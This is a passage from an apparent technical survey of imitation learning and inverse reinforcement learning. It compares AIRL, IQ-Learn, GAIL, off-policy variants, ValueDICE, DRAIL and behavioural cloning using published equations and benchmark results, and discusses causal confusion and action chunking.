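Even a correct reward can be slow to learn from. If the only reward is at the destination, a new policy gets no guidance on the way there. The ideal potential for shaping the reward is the optimal value function, because the policy can then find the best action by looking one step ahead. But engineers rarely have an accurate estimate of that function in the states a new policy visits. EvIL searches for a good potential by randomly changing its parameters, training policies with each version, and moving towards the versions that make training most efficient.

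McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed similar retraining failures for rewards learned from human preferences. They point out that researchers mostly evaluate the policy trained alongside the reward, which can hide these failures completely.

### AIRL: separating the goal from the route

In adversarial IRL (AIRL), Fu and colleagues give the discriminator a particular form:

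$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The training program already has the learner's probability π(a|s) and inserts it into the discriminator, so only f has to be learned. When the learner matches the expert, D is again 1/2 everywhere, but f now equals $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the log-probability of the expert's action.

BC estimates the same log-probabilities, so f alone is no more reusable than a clone. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two networks:

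$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The network g depends only on the state and is meant to represent the reward, while h represents the shaping. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, or f with an entropy bonus. After training, engineers keep g and discard h.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the soft value plus a constant, under these conditions:

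- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The environment is deterministic, so an action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
- The expert is soft-optimal, and training reaches the point where the learner matches it.
- The states are *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The last condition is needed to rule out leftover shaping in g. Since g can't depend on the action, any potential in it must be the same for every state that can come next from a given state. In the lane example, the centre can lead to the centre or the edge, and the edge can lead to the edge or the verge. All three states must therefore have the same potential, which adds only a constant to the reward.

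A counterexample is a robot on a chequered floor that has to move to a neighbouring square at every step. It always alternates between white and black squares, so the two colours can have different potentials. The recovered reward may then be too high on white squares and too low on black ones. This error does not affect the robot's behaviour, but it could affect the behaviour of a robot that can stand still.

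The restriction to states also excludes some ordinary preferences. A driver who dislikes jerking the wheel cares about actions, and g can't represent this unless the state includes the previous steering angle. Fu and colleagues prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. The restriction can reduce performance when the dynamics stay the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one.

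### The maze, the ant and later tests

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In the maze task, a point has to reach a goal behind a wall. It must go round the left side of the wall during training and round the right side in the test. In the other task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and the test version has two shrunken, disabled front legs. Fu and colleagues report these mean scores over five runs, where higher is better:

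| Method | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, original policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the point reached the goal almost as efficiently as with the true reward. The state-action reward led it back towards the route that the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, but its score was only 41% of its score with the true reward.

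The GAIL row isn't directly comparable with the AIRL rows, because Fu and colleagues transferred GAIL's policy without further training but trained the AIRL policies in the new environment. State-action AIRL is a fairer control because its policy was also trained there, and it still failed. The experiment didn't test BC, but a cloned policy would also have stayed fixed after the change, so a result like GAIL's seems likely.

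Restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself either. GAN-guided cost learning, an older adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories, scored −41.8 and −43.4 with state-only rewards. It had already performed poorly on the original tasks.

Fu and colleagues justify AIRL by matching its discriminator's gradient to that of maximum causal entropy IRL, but Arenz and Neumann show that the two gradients coincide only after convergence, when the learner already matches the demonstrations perfectly. They also point out that AIRL's discriminator contains the policy, so it changes whenever the policy does, which the usual theory of adversarial training doesn't cover. But they also show that AIRL is an instance of their own non-adversarial method, so it shares that method's stronger convergence guarantees.

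The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm also affects the learned reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses fresh experience for each update. They then train the new policy with soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience.

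When AIRL is used only for imitation, its results replicate better on some tasks than on others. The *Benchmark Summary* for `imitation`, an open-source library of these algorithms, scores random behaviour as 0 and the expert as 1. Over ten runs, AIRL averaged 0.98 on Ant and 0.97 on Swimmer, but 0.63 on Half-Cheetah, with a standard deviation of 0.41. These runs did not test whether the learned reward transfers.

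Results on real data are more mixed. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 ships in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide. They judged each reward by how well it predicted a ship's next move, how realistic its complete routes were, and whether a new agent could learn to reach its destination from the frozen reward.

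The three tests ranked the rewards differently. A simplified form of AIRL, which uses the discriminator's raw output as the reward, predicted moves much better than classical maximum causal entropy IRL, whose reward is a weighted sum of features. New agents trained on the simplified AIRL reward reached 59% of held-out destinations, and the classical reward did worst on this test. But the classical reward produced the most realistic routes, at 0.77 times the true length, while the simplified AIRL routes were at least twelve times too long. A frozen GAIL signal trained new agents about as well as the simplified AIRL reward, and the original state-only AIRL trained them best. A GAIL discriminator that hasn't reached the flat optimum can therefore still provide a usable reward.

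### Demonstrations from more than one environment

Collecting demonstrations under different dynamics reduces the ambiguity. If the log also included driving on the road with the frozen edge, it would show the expert staying in the centre. The shaped reward favours spinning the wheels at the edge, so it couldn't explain this behaviour, and IRL would reject it.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that earlier conditions for reward transfer, which assume complete knowledge of the experts' policies, do not guarantee transfer when the demonstrations are finite. However, a reward transfers to any dynamics if it makes two experts nearly optimal in two sufficiently different environments. A reward learned from a single environment can also be adequate when the new environment is close enough to the original.

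Engineers can then choose environments for the information they provide. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on sets of 100 small mazes that share the same three goals. Choosing each maze for its expected information worked as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than another.

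### IQ-Learn: reading a reward off a Q-function

GAIL and AIRL both train two functions against each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replace them with a single soft Q-function, which determines both a policy and a reward:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s').$$

The second formula runs the usual calculation backwards. If an action's total value is 3, the next state's value is 2.5 and γ is 0.9, the immediate reward must be 3 − 2.25 = 0.75. IQ-Learn chooses the Q-function that maximises

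$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

The first term raises the implied reward along the expert's path. The second lowers the value of the starting state $s_0$, which keeps Q from being high everywhere. The function φ limits extreme rewards, for example by subtracting a multiple of the reward's square. When the set of actions is finite, this is a single concave objective with no opposing player, and Garg and colleagues prove that it has the same solution as the corresponding adversarial game.

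The solution is unique, but the reward IQ-Learn recovers may not be the expert's. Many rewards fit the demonstrations, and a different penalty in φ could lead to another one.

On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. That is good evidence that they track the task in the original environment. However, Garg and colleagues warn that the rewards depend on the dynamics, which prevents simple reuse elsewhere. Substituting log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) shows why:

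$$r(s,a,s') = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s').$$

This reward is the policy's own log-probability plus a shaping term. As with the clone, retraining on it with an entropy bonus returns the same policy under any dynamics. Garg and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids this problem by estimating a state-only reward.

### Inspecting, reusing and optimising a learned reward

For someone overseeing the lane-keeping car, the methods leave behind quite different things:

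| Method | What remains | Can a person read it? | Use after the environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Log-probabilities of actions | Only as a record of the policy's preferences | Leads back to the clone |
| Classical IRL | Weights on chosen features | Yes, if the features are few and meaningful | Can train a new policy, but shaping may mislead it |
| GAIL | The last discriminator | Not directly | No guarantee, even without a change |
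| AIRL, state-only | A network g(s) | In small environments, as a map | Can train a new policy under the conditions above |
| IQ-Learn | A Q-function | Not directly | Leads back to the same policy |

Fu and colleagues could plot their maze reward and see that it was highest around the goal. The reward in the Arctic study can't be plotted this way because it depends on 20 features, including ice thickness and wind. A person could still check the classical version's weights to see, for instance, whether thicker ice lowers the reward. That version produced the most realistic routes but was the worst at training new agents, so engineers may not want to use the reward that is easiest to check.

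Inspecting a reward network that takes images as input can reveal a fault without showing how much it matters. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, on rewards trained to match a known true reward. In one game, the map suggested that the network was using only the image after each move, although the true reward depended on more than that. The network's output was still nearly correct on its training data, but in a modified game the network would have rewarded the agent for going to an object that destroyed the goal. The paper concludes that such tools can show when a reward's output changes but can't directly predict the effect on a policy.

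Retraining is a more direct check. Engineers can freeze the reward, train several new policies from scratch, and watch how they drive, first on the original road and then on an altered one. They should also train for longer than the reward-learning phase did, because some failures only appear in longer runs. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on rewards corrected with human feedback were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training continued for substantially more steps than the correction phase had used. The paper advises using the same number of steps in both phases. These rewards came from feedback rather than demonstrations, but the risk applies to any frozen reward, including AIRL's g, because longer optimisation gives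 the policy more chances to find states where the reward is wrong.

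## Simulated control experiments: demonstrations saved and interaction spent

AIL is useful even if nobody reuses its reward, as long as its policy is better than one trained by behavioural cloning. Most of the evidence that AIL can produce a better policy comes from simulated robots, where practice is easy to run and a built-in score measures the result. The experiments compare how many demonstrations each method needs and how many practice steps it takes.

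### GAIL's first tests

In 2016, Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine tasks. Three were classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In a fourth, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other five, simulated bodies have to run or hop. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded its demonstrations. Most datasets had 1 to 25 demonstrations, but those for Humanoid, a human figure with 17 controls, had 80 to 240. Each demonstration supplied only about 50 state-action pairs.

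The experiments also included two forms of apprenticeship learning, which used exactly as much interaction with the environment as GAIL but compared the learner with the expert on fixed features. The table lists Abbeel and Ng's form as "feature matching". Its scores are the published ones, rescaled so that random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Pairs in smallest dataset | Practice steps | BC | Feature matching | GAIL | BC with largest dataset |
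|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 200 | 25 million | 1 | 100 | 101 | 95 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | 25 million | −4 | 21 | 101 | 84 |
| Walker | 200 | 25 million | 0 | 54 | 73 | 24 |
| Ant | 200 | 25 million | 39 | −46 | 76 | 77 |
| Humanoid | 4,000 | 75 million | 13 | 53 | 107 | 59 |
| Reacher | 200 | 10 million | 82 | – | −61 | 98 |

GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance on the five locomotion tasks at almost every dataset size. BC needed far more data, and on Humanoid it stayed below 60% even with 240 demonstrations. On Reacher, however, BC did well with four demonstrations, while GAIL did worse than random actions. With 18 demonstrations, GAIL reached 89%, or up to 98% with an entropy bonus, which was level with BC.

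The feature-matching scores help separate the effect of practice from that of the neural-network discriminator. On Hopper, feature matching equalled the expert with the same 200 pairs that left BC at 1%, so practice with a simple comparison was enough and the neural network added almost nothing. On HalfCheetah, feature matching reached only 21% with the same amount of practice, so the learned discriminator accounted for most of the improvement.

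The scores for the five moving bodies come from one trained policy per dataset, tested over 50 episodes. Having only one policy per dataset may explain why BC scored 89 on Walker with 11 demonstrations but only 19 with 18. Small differences between the methods on these tasks mean little, but a difference as large as 1 against 101 is unlikely to be luck.

GAIL saved demonstrations but needed a lot of interaction with the environment. On Hopper it took 125,000 steps of interaction for every demonstrated state-action pair. GAIL replaced the hand-written reward used to train the expert by reinforcement learning, but Ho and Ermon reported that it needed about as much interaction as that training did.

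### How much the thinned demonstrations hurt cloning

A full Hopper episode can last 1,000 steps, so 50 state-action pairs are about one step in twenty. At that rate, four full demonstrations provide 200 labelled actions instead of 4,000. Ho and Ermon also set aside 30% of BC's pairs to decide when to stop training, which left 140 for BC to learn from. Later researchers used the same subsampling to make the tasks harder.

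Thinning the demonstrations to every twentieth step affects GAIL less than BC, because GAIL's policy can find the missing actions between logged states by practising. BC can only interpolate between the logged steps, though it doesn't lose quite a factor of twenty in information, because neighbouring steps in an episode are nearly duplicates. Reacher fits this explanation, since its standard episodes last only 50 steps and the demonstrations were probably complete.

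The results differ when the demonstrations are complete. In *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2024), Lai, Wang and colleagues trained several methods on a walking task with five full episodes of 1,000 steps each. BC did better than GAIL and three of its variants, and only the new method, DRAIL, was competitive with BC. The five episodes contained four times as many state-action pairs as the largest Walker dataset in the 2016 tests, on which BC had scored 24.

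The two experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of thinning. There is still a case for AIL when demonstrations are very scarce, because with a single full episode BC's results became unstable while DRAIL's return stayed above 4,500. The 2016 results show that GAIL can learn from very sparse records, but they exaggerate its advantage over BC for someone who has complete recordings.

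### Half a million agents

GAIL has many adjustable parts, and papers often change several at once. To find out which ones matter, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and used it to train over 500,000 agents (*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, 2021).

The study used the five moving bodies and three tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand: turning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail. Each dataset contained every twentieth state-action pair from 11 demonstrations. The first sweep trained more than 120,000 agents, each with randomly chosen values for 57 settings. A second sweep excluded the clearly bad values and trained another 250,000 agents. The study compared two values of a setting by the 95th percentile of performance among the agents that used each value. This is roughly the best result to expect from trying 13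 random configurations, so the findings describe AIL after some tuning.

Several of the choices that mattered most had little to do with the theory of imitation:

- **Scaling the inputs.** Rescaling each observation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 often changed performance more than the choice of reward formula did. It helped on some tasks and hurt on others.
- **The reinforcement-learning algorithm.** Algorithms that reuse old experience learned from far fewer practice steps than PPO, which mostly doesn't.
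- **The discount factor.** Values between 0.97 and 0.99 worked well on every task.
- **Restraining the discriminator.** On the four easiest bodies, AIL did very well without any explicit restraint. On Humanoid and the hand tasks it needed one, but ordinary techniques such as dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) were nearly as good as those designed for adversarial training.

The discriminator worked best with a single hidden layer. Without internal constraints, it also needed a learning rate more than a hundred times smaller than the policy's. Both results suggest that a discriminator can easily become too accurate to guide the policy.

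Interactions between settings make smaller studies hard to trust. For example, one restraint could look better than another only because the chosen learning rate suited it. Orsini and colleagues avoided part of this problem by varying the settings together, but they mainly compared versions of AIL with each other, so their results don't show how an equally tuned BC policy would have done.

### Human demonstrations change the ranking

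For the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues used demonstrations from both a person and a trained policy, and the best settings differed between the two. The best reward formula was the log ratio log D − log(1 − D) with the policy's demonstrations, but −log(1 − D) was better with the human ones. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions usually helped with the policy's demonstrations but hurt with the human ones. A smaller, more strongly regularised discriminator also worked better with human data, probably because a person's habits are easier to memorise.

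Human demonstrators can pause to think, which makes "do nothing" the most common action in states where a different action would be useful. The demonstrator also decided when the task was finished, so the recordings varied in length, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The learner might have to make the same movement at a different speed, which would make an exact match with the demonstration impossible.

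Orsini and colleagues suggest that the divergences behind the rewards explain why the best reward changes. The reverse KL divergence behind the log ratio becomes infinite if the learner visits even one state the expert never visits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence behind −log(1 − D) can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so an unavoidable mismatch does less damage. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes a perfect discriminator, and two tasks are too few to test it properly. Chirra and colleagues' search for new reward formulas would be more useful in practice if its tests included human demonstrations.

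### Reusing old practice

The original GAIL is *on-policy*, which means it discards each batch of episodes after one update to the policy. An *off-policy* method stores every step in a *replay buffer* and trains on it many times. It also trains a second network, the *critic*, on single stored steps to estimate the total future reward of an action, so it doesn't need complete new episodes for each update.

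Blondé and Kalousis (2019), in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, added a replay buffer and a critic to GAIL. On five simulated tasks, including Reacher, Hopper and Walker, their method reached expert performance with roughly 10 to 100 times less interaction with the environment. GAIL sometimes failed to reach it. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) reported that a similar method reduced interaction by a factor of 10 on average.

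A robot that makes 50 decisions a second needs about 139 hours of continuous movement to take 25 million steps. A tenth as many steps would take 14 hours, and a hundredth would take 83 minutes. This saves movement time, not computation. Blondé and Kalousis note that their training generally took longer in wall-clock time because it replays the same experience so often.

Replay also departs from GAIL's theory, in which the discriminator compares the expert with the current learner, because the buffer contains steps from many older policies. Suppose the expert and the current learner both spend 6% of their time on some state-action pair, while the older policies averaged 2%. A discriminator trained only on the buffer would output 0.06/0.08 = 0.75 instead of 0.5, and would keep rewarding the learner for a visit rate that already matches the expert's. Blondé and Kalousis therefore also trained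 their discriminator on the newest steps. The distortion seems tolerable in practice, since Orsini and colleagues got their best results with the largest buffers.

Many off-policy algorithms replay the steps with the largest prediction errors more often. When Blondé and Kalousis tried this, their method no longer learned good policies consistently. They suspect that the learned reward is sometimes wrong and that this kind of replay concentrates on steps whose rewards are wrongly high.

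### Matching without the usual reinforcement-learning step

Other researchers tried to remove the reinforcement-learning step altogether. Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (ASAF) by building a policy into the discriminator:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\prod_t \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\prod_t \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here τ is an episode, π is the policy that produced the latest practice, and $\tilde\pi$ is a new policy. The environment's transition probabilities would appear in every product, so they cancel. Training D to separate the expert's episodes from the learner's adjusts only $\tilde\pi$, and the best possible $\tilde\pi$ is the expert's policy. The learner then uses $\tilde\pi$ for the next round of practice. Each policy update is therefore a classification problem. ASAF was competitive with standard imitation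 methods, but it still requires practice in every round because the classifier needs episodes from the learner.

ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2020) introduced in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, can do without practice as well. It still trains two networks against each other, but it writes the discriminating function as the difference between a function ν now and its discounted value one step later. The average of this difference over the learner's visits telescopes, much as a shaping reward does:

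$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[\nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\nu(s',a')\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

Computing the left side requires the learner's visits, but the right side requires only starting states and the learner's first action in each. The rest of the objective uses the expert's logged data, so ValueDICE can train entirely offline. It appeared to beat BC offline, which would have meant that matching the expert's visits helps even without interacting with the environment.

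*Rethinking ValueDICE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) re-examined this result and showed that ValueDICE can reduce to BC when it trains offline. BC also came close to expert performance when trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights. ValueDICE succeeded with complete demonstrations but failed when steps were removed from them. Its better offline scores therefore reflected a poorly regularised BC baseline more than an advantage of matching visits.

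### Why starting from a clone helps little

Orsini and colleagues found that starting adversarial training from a cloned policy instead of a random one helped very little on most tasks. Cloning needs no interaction with the environment, and Ho and Ermon had expected that starting from a clone would make GAIL learn much faster. But the policy usually got worse soon after adversarial training began, since the discriminator and critic that trained it were still random.

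Xu, Chen and colleagues analysed this problem for a finite list of states. They bound the average imitation gap over K rounds by a sum of several errors. One measures how far the first policy is from the expert's, and cloning reduces it. Another, the *reward error*, measures how badly the first reward compares the expert with the first policy:

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[\big(V^{E}_{r^*} - V^{1}_{r^*}\big) - \big(V^{E}_{r_1} - V^{1}_{r_1}\big)\Big].$$

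$V^E$ and $V^1$ are the expected total rewards of the expert and the first policy, under either the true reward $r^*$ or the initial reward $r_1$. Suppose the first policy is a clone that earns 10 points less than the expert under the true reward, but 4 points more under a random initial reward. The bracketed term is then 10 − (−4) = 14. This adds 1.4 points to the bound on the average gap over ten rounds, but only 0.014 over a thousand. The damage is therefore greatest early in training, when a good starting policy should have helped.

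The CoPT-AIL method also initialises the reward with the clone's log-probability of each action, which requires no extra training. Since this is approximately a shaping reward, it should rank the expert and the clone roughly correctly from the first round.

The guarantee improves on the known bound for standard AIL only with enough demonstrations. In the three-state lane example, no number of demonstrations is enough, because the clone visits the edge and the expert never does. The analysis also assumes exact values for each action, so it does not account for the untrained critic, which Orsini and colleagues also blamed.

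The experiments covered eight simulated DMControl tasks, with 10 or 20 demonstrations and three training runs per method. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the earlier methods on all eight tasks and reached near-expert performance with much less interaction on four. Initializing only the policy with behavioural cloning was about as slow as starting from scratch, and was unstable on two tasks. This supports the idea that the initial reward was a large part of the problem.

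Xu, Chen and colleagues also measured the reward error directly on six tasks, as an average per step:

| Task | Random initial reward | Reward from the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 56.76 | 1.51 |
| Walker Run | 52.44 | 1.49 |
| Hopper Hop | 35.21 | 0.63 |
| Finger Spin | 27.66 | 1.93 |
| Hopper Stand | 7.30 | 1.84 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 2.69 | −10.77 |

The error fell sharply on five tasks. On Cartpole Swingup it became negative and larger in magnitude, meaning that the clone's reward exaggerated the expert's lead. A negative error doesn't worsen the bound, and CoPT-AIL learned quickly on this task too. But the error shows that the clone's log-probability isn't always an accurate reward.

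### DRAIL and a stronger form of cloning

In many comparisons, the BC policy is a small network that outputs one average action. *Diffusion Policy* is a stronger form of BC that still learns only from recorded demonstrations. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains, so it can represent several good actions in the same state.

DRAIL uses a diffusion model as the discriminator. Noise is added to a state-action pair, and the model predicts that noise twice, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "learner". If the prediction error is 0.2 with the expert label and 0.9 with the learner label, the pair looks like the expert's. The discriminator outputs 0.67, the sigmoid of the 0.7 difference between the errors. DRAIL's reward is the log-odds of that output, which is the difference itself, 0.7. Each pair needs only two predictions, whereas a full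 sequence of denoising steps would be too slow for the millions of rewards that training requires.

Lai and colleagues compared DRAIL with BC, Diffusion Policy and four other adversarial methods on six tasks, and DRAIL was the best or close to the best on each. In the most informative test, a robot arm pushed a block to a target, with twice as much variation in the starting positions and targets as in the demonstrations. DRAIL succeeded in more than 95% of attempts and Diffusion Policy in about 79%. None of the other adversarial methods did better than Diffusion Policy, even though they also trained by interacting with the environment and Diffusion Policy used only the demonstrations. One of them, DiffAIL, averaged 41% because some of its training runs failed completely.

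A stronger policy network can therefore make BC outperform ordinary AIL, even on states outside the demonstrations. DRAIL's lead over Diffusion Policy could come from its interaction with the environment, its discriminator or both. Its lead over GAIL is better evidence for the discriminator, because GAIL also interacts with the environment. When Lai and colleagues cut the block-pushing data by 90%, to 2,000 pairs, DRAIL still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the other adversarial methods fell below 50%.

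### A game where more data didn't help

In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) tested BC on Klask, a table-top game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. They trained BC on 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million steps of play by a reinforcement-learning expert, with five training runs for each dataset size.

As the dataset grew, the share of variation in the expert's actions that the clone could predict on new data rose steadily from 44% to 67%. But its results in play didn't improve. At every dataset size, its goal difference was about 0.015 per episode worse than the expert's. Sohm and colleagues conclude that covariate shift, rather than a lack of data, limits BC here.

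That conclusion needs some caution because the experiments used one small network, with two layers of 64 units, and a learner that can't represent the expert will also stop improving. The BC tests also set the velocity readings to zero, because velocities in the human recordings nearly revealed the recorded actions, so a single observation didn't show which way the ball was moving. Goals are also a coarse measure, since a difference of 0.015 is one goal in about 67 episodes. The clone trained on 5 million steps did touch the ball more often. On the physical robot, though, it engaged the ball 31% less often than the expert and took longer to regain contact after losing it.

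GAIL didn't solve the problem either. After about 5 million practice steps, it scored 1.36 goals for each one it conceded against a BC policy, but it mostly waited near the centre and put its own peg into its goal in about a fifth of episodes. Its discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, but the discriminator's output varied only between 0.50 and 0.52 as that distance changed, which gave the policy very little to learn from. GAIL could also move its peg five times as fast as the expert, and almost always did. This is a weak test of GAIL, because the discriminator may have distinguished the learner from the expert by speed alone.

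| Experiment | Demonstrations | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon, Humanoid | 240, about 50 pairs each | 75 million steps for GAIL | GAIL 108% of expert, BC 59% |
| Blondé and Kalousis, five tasks | Several dataset sizes | 10 to 100 times less than GAIL | Expert level |
| Orsini and colleagues, five bodies and a hand | 11, every twentieth pair | Far less off-policy than with PPO | Very good on the four easiest bodies |
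| Xu, Chen and colleagues, eight tasks | 10 or 20 | Much less than earlier methods on four tasks | Near-expert on those four |
| Lai and colleagues, walking | 5 of 1,000 steps each | None for BC | BC ahead of GAIL, DRAIL competitive with BC |
| Lai and colleagues, pushing with doubled variation | 20,311 pairs | None for Diffusion Policy | DRAIL over 95%, Diffusion Policy 79% |
| Sohm and colleagues, Klask | 80,000 to 5 million steps | None for BC | BC 0.015 goals per episode below the expert at every size |

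Sohm and colleagues also had policies practise Klask with a hand-written reward and no discriminator. When the reward counted only goals, policies that started at random put their own peg into their goal in 34% of episodes, compared with 13% for policies that started from a clone. Two of the five random starts caused most of that difference. Adding simple terms to the reward, such as a penalty for this mistake and a bonus for touching the ball, reduced the rate for random starts to about 5%, and starting from a clone then made no detectable difference. This reward had only eight terms and, unlike GAIL's discriminator, was meaningful from the first step of practice.

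## Diagnostic experiments: what each method learns wrongly

GAIL's poor play on Klask had several possible causes, so it was hard to tell what its discriminator had got wrong. Other experiments isolate a single cause by changing one thing, such as adding an extra input to the policy or extra blocks to a table, and keeping the rest of the training the same.

### Braking because the brake light is on

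Giving a clone more information can make it drive worse through *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that receives the whole camera image can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. If engineers mask the dashboard, the clone has to rely on seeing a pedestrian in the road instead.

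Suppose a log of 300 frames contains one stop, during which the driver brakes for 30 frames. The rule "brake if the brake light is already on" is wrong only on the frame where braking starts and the frame just after it ends, so it matches 99.3% of the driver's actions. On the road, a car that follows this rule never brakes, because nothing turns the light on.

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained clones on five simulated tasks: MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill), Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version, the observation included the previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no symbol. Both versions used the same demonstrations and network architecture.

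The clones approached expert performance as the number of demonstrations grew, but when the previous action was added to their input, they needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone with the previous action added as a symbol had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the clone without it, but scored worse in play.

In these tests the misleading input was added on purpose, but driving logs contain similar ones. de Haan and colleagues cite results by Dequan Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic driving game. A clone that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't. But it drove about half as far, with an average of 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. (The collision counts varied a lot, so the distance is probably the firmer result.)

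De Haan's remedy is to train one network with random subsets of its inputs masked, then run the policy with different masks, record the total reward of each episode, and use linear regression to estimate which inputs help. This took tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper. The method needs either a score for each episode, which an imitation learner normally lacks, or queries to the expert.

GAIL needs neither. On Hopper, its learning curves were about the same with and without the previous action in the input, probably because a policy that just repeats its previous action soon reaches states the expert never visits. But GAIL took about 1,500 episodes to match the masking method. On the Atari games it never did better than chance, so the experiment doesn't show that GAIL avoids causal confusion when it learns from images.

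Two papers offer remedies other than practice. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) address the common case in which the clone copies the previous action. Their method works entirely offline because they know in advance which input is misleading. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose which inputs to mask by setting the system's starting state, without querying the expert or using a reward.

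### Unlimited demonstrations

When a clone trained on a fixed set of demonstrations fails, it is hard to rule out that it had too few examples. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, removed this possibility with OCBench, a set of 28 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The demonstrations come from scripted policies that imitate some properties of human movement: smooth, narrow paths, varied strategies, and occasional mistakes followed by recoveries. One GPU can generate up to 200,000 simulated steps a second, so Park and Levine could replace the training data with 25,000 new episodes after every 100,000 training steps.

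Even with this supply, a clone that chose one action at a time almost always failed to move a single block, or a single disk in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A clone that chose 25 actions at once and carried them out before its next observation did far better. This technique is called *action chunking*, and at 50 actions a second, each chunk lasts half a second.

Chunking may help because the policy makes fewer decisions, which gives errors fewer chances to compound. Park and Levine tested this with a policy that chose an action at every step but based it on a state from up to nine steps earlier. It performed well, though not as well as chunking. They conclude that compounding errors alone may not explain the gap, since this policy makes decisions as often as the one that failed.

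In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that delayed policies often match chunking on human demonstrations, both in simulation and on real robots. But they interpret the result differently, arguing that acting on old observations also reduces compounding error. The delayed policies' performance is therefore good evidence that the robot doesn't have to commit to a whole sequence of actions, but weaker evidence that compounding error is unimportant.

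The other main explanation is that the demonstrator follows a plan the current state doesn't reveal. Suppose half the demonstrations approach a block from the left and half from the right, and both kinds pass through the same arm position. A one-step clone can change sides 50 times a second, while a chunked clone can change only twice a second. To test this explanation, Park and Levine had the script make a new plan at every step, so the data no longer contained long-lived plans. The gap between one-step and chunked policies shrank but didn't disappear, which suggests hidden plans and compounding errors both contribute.

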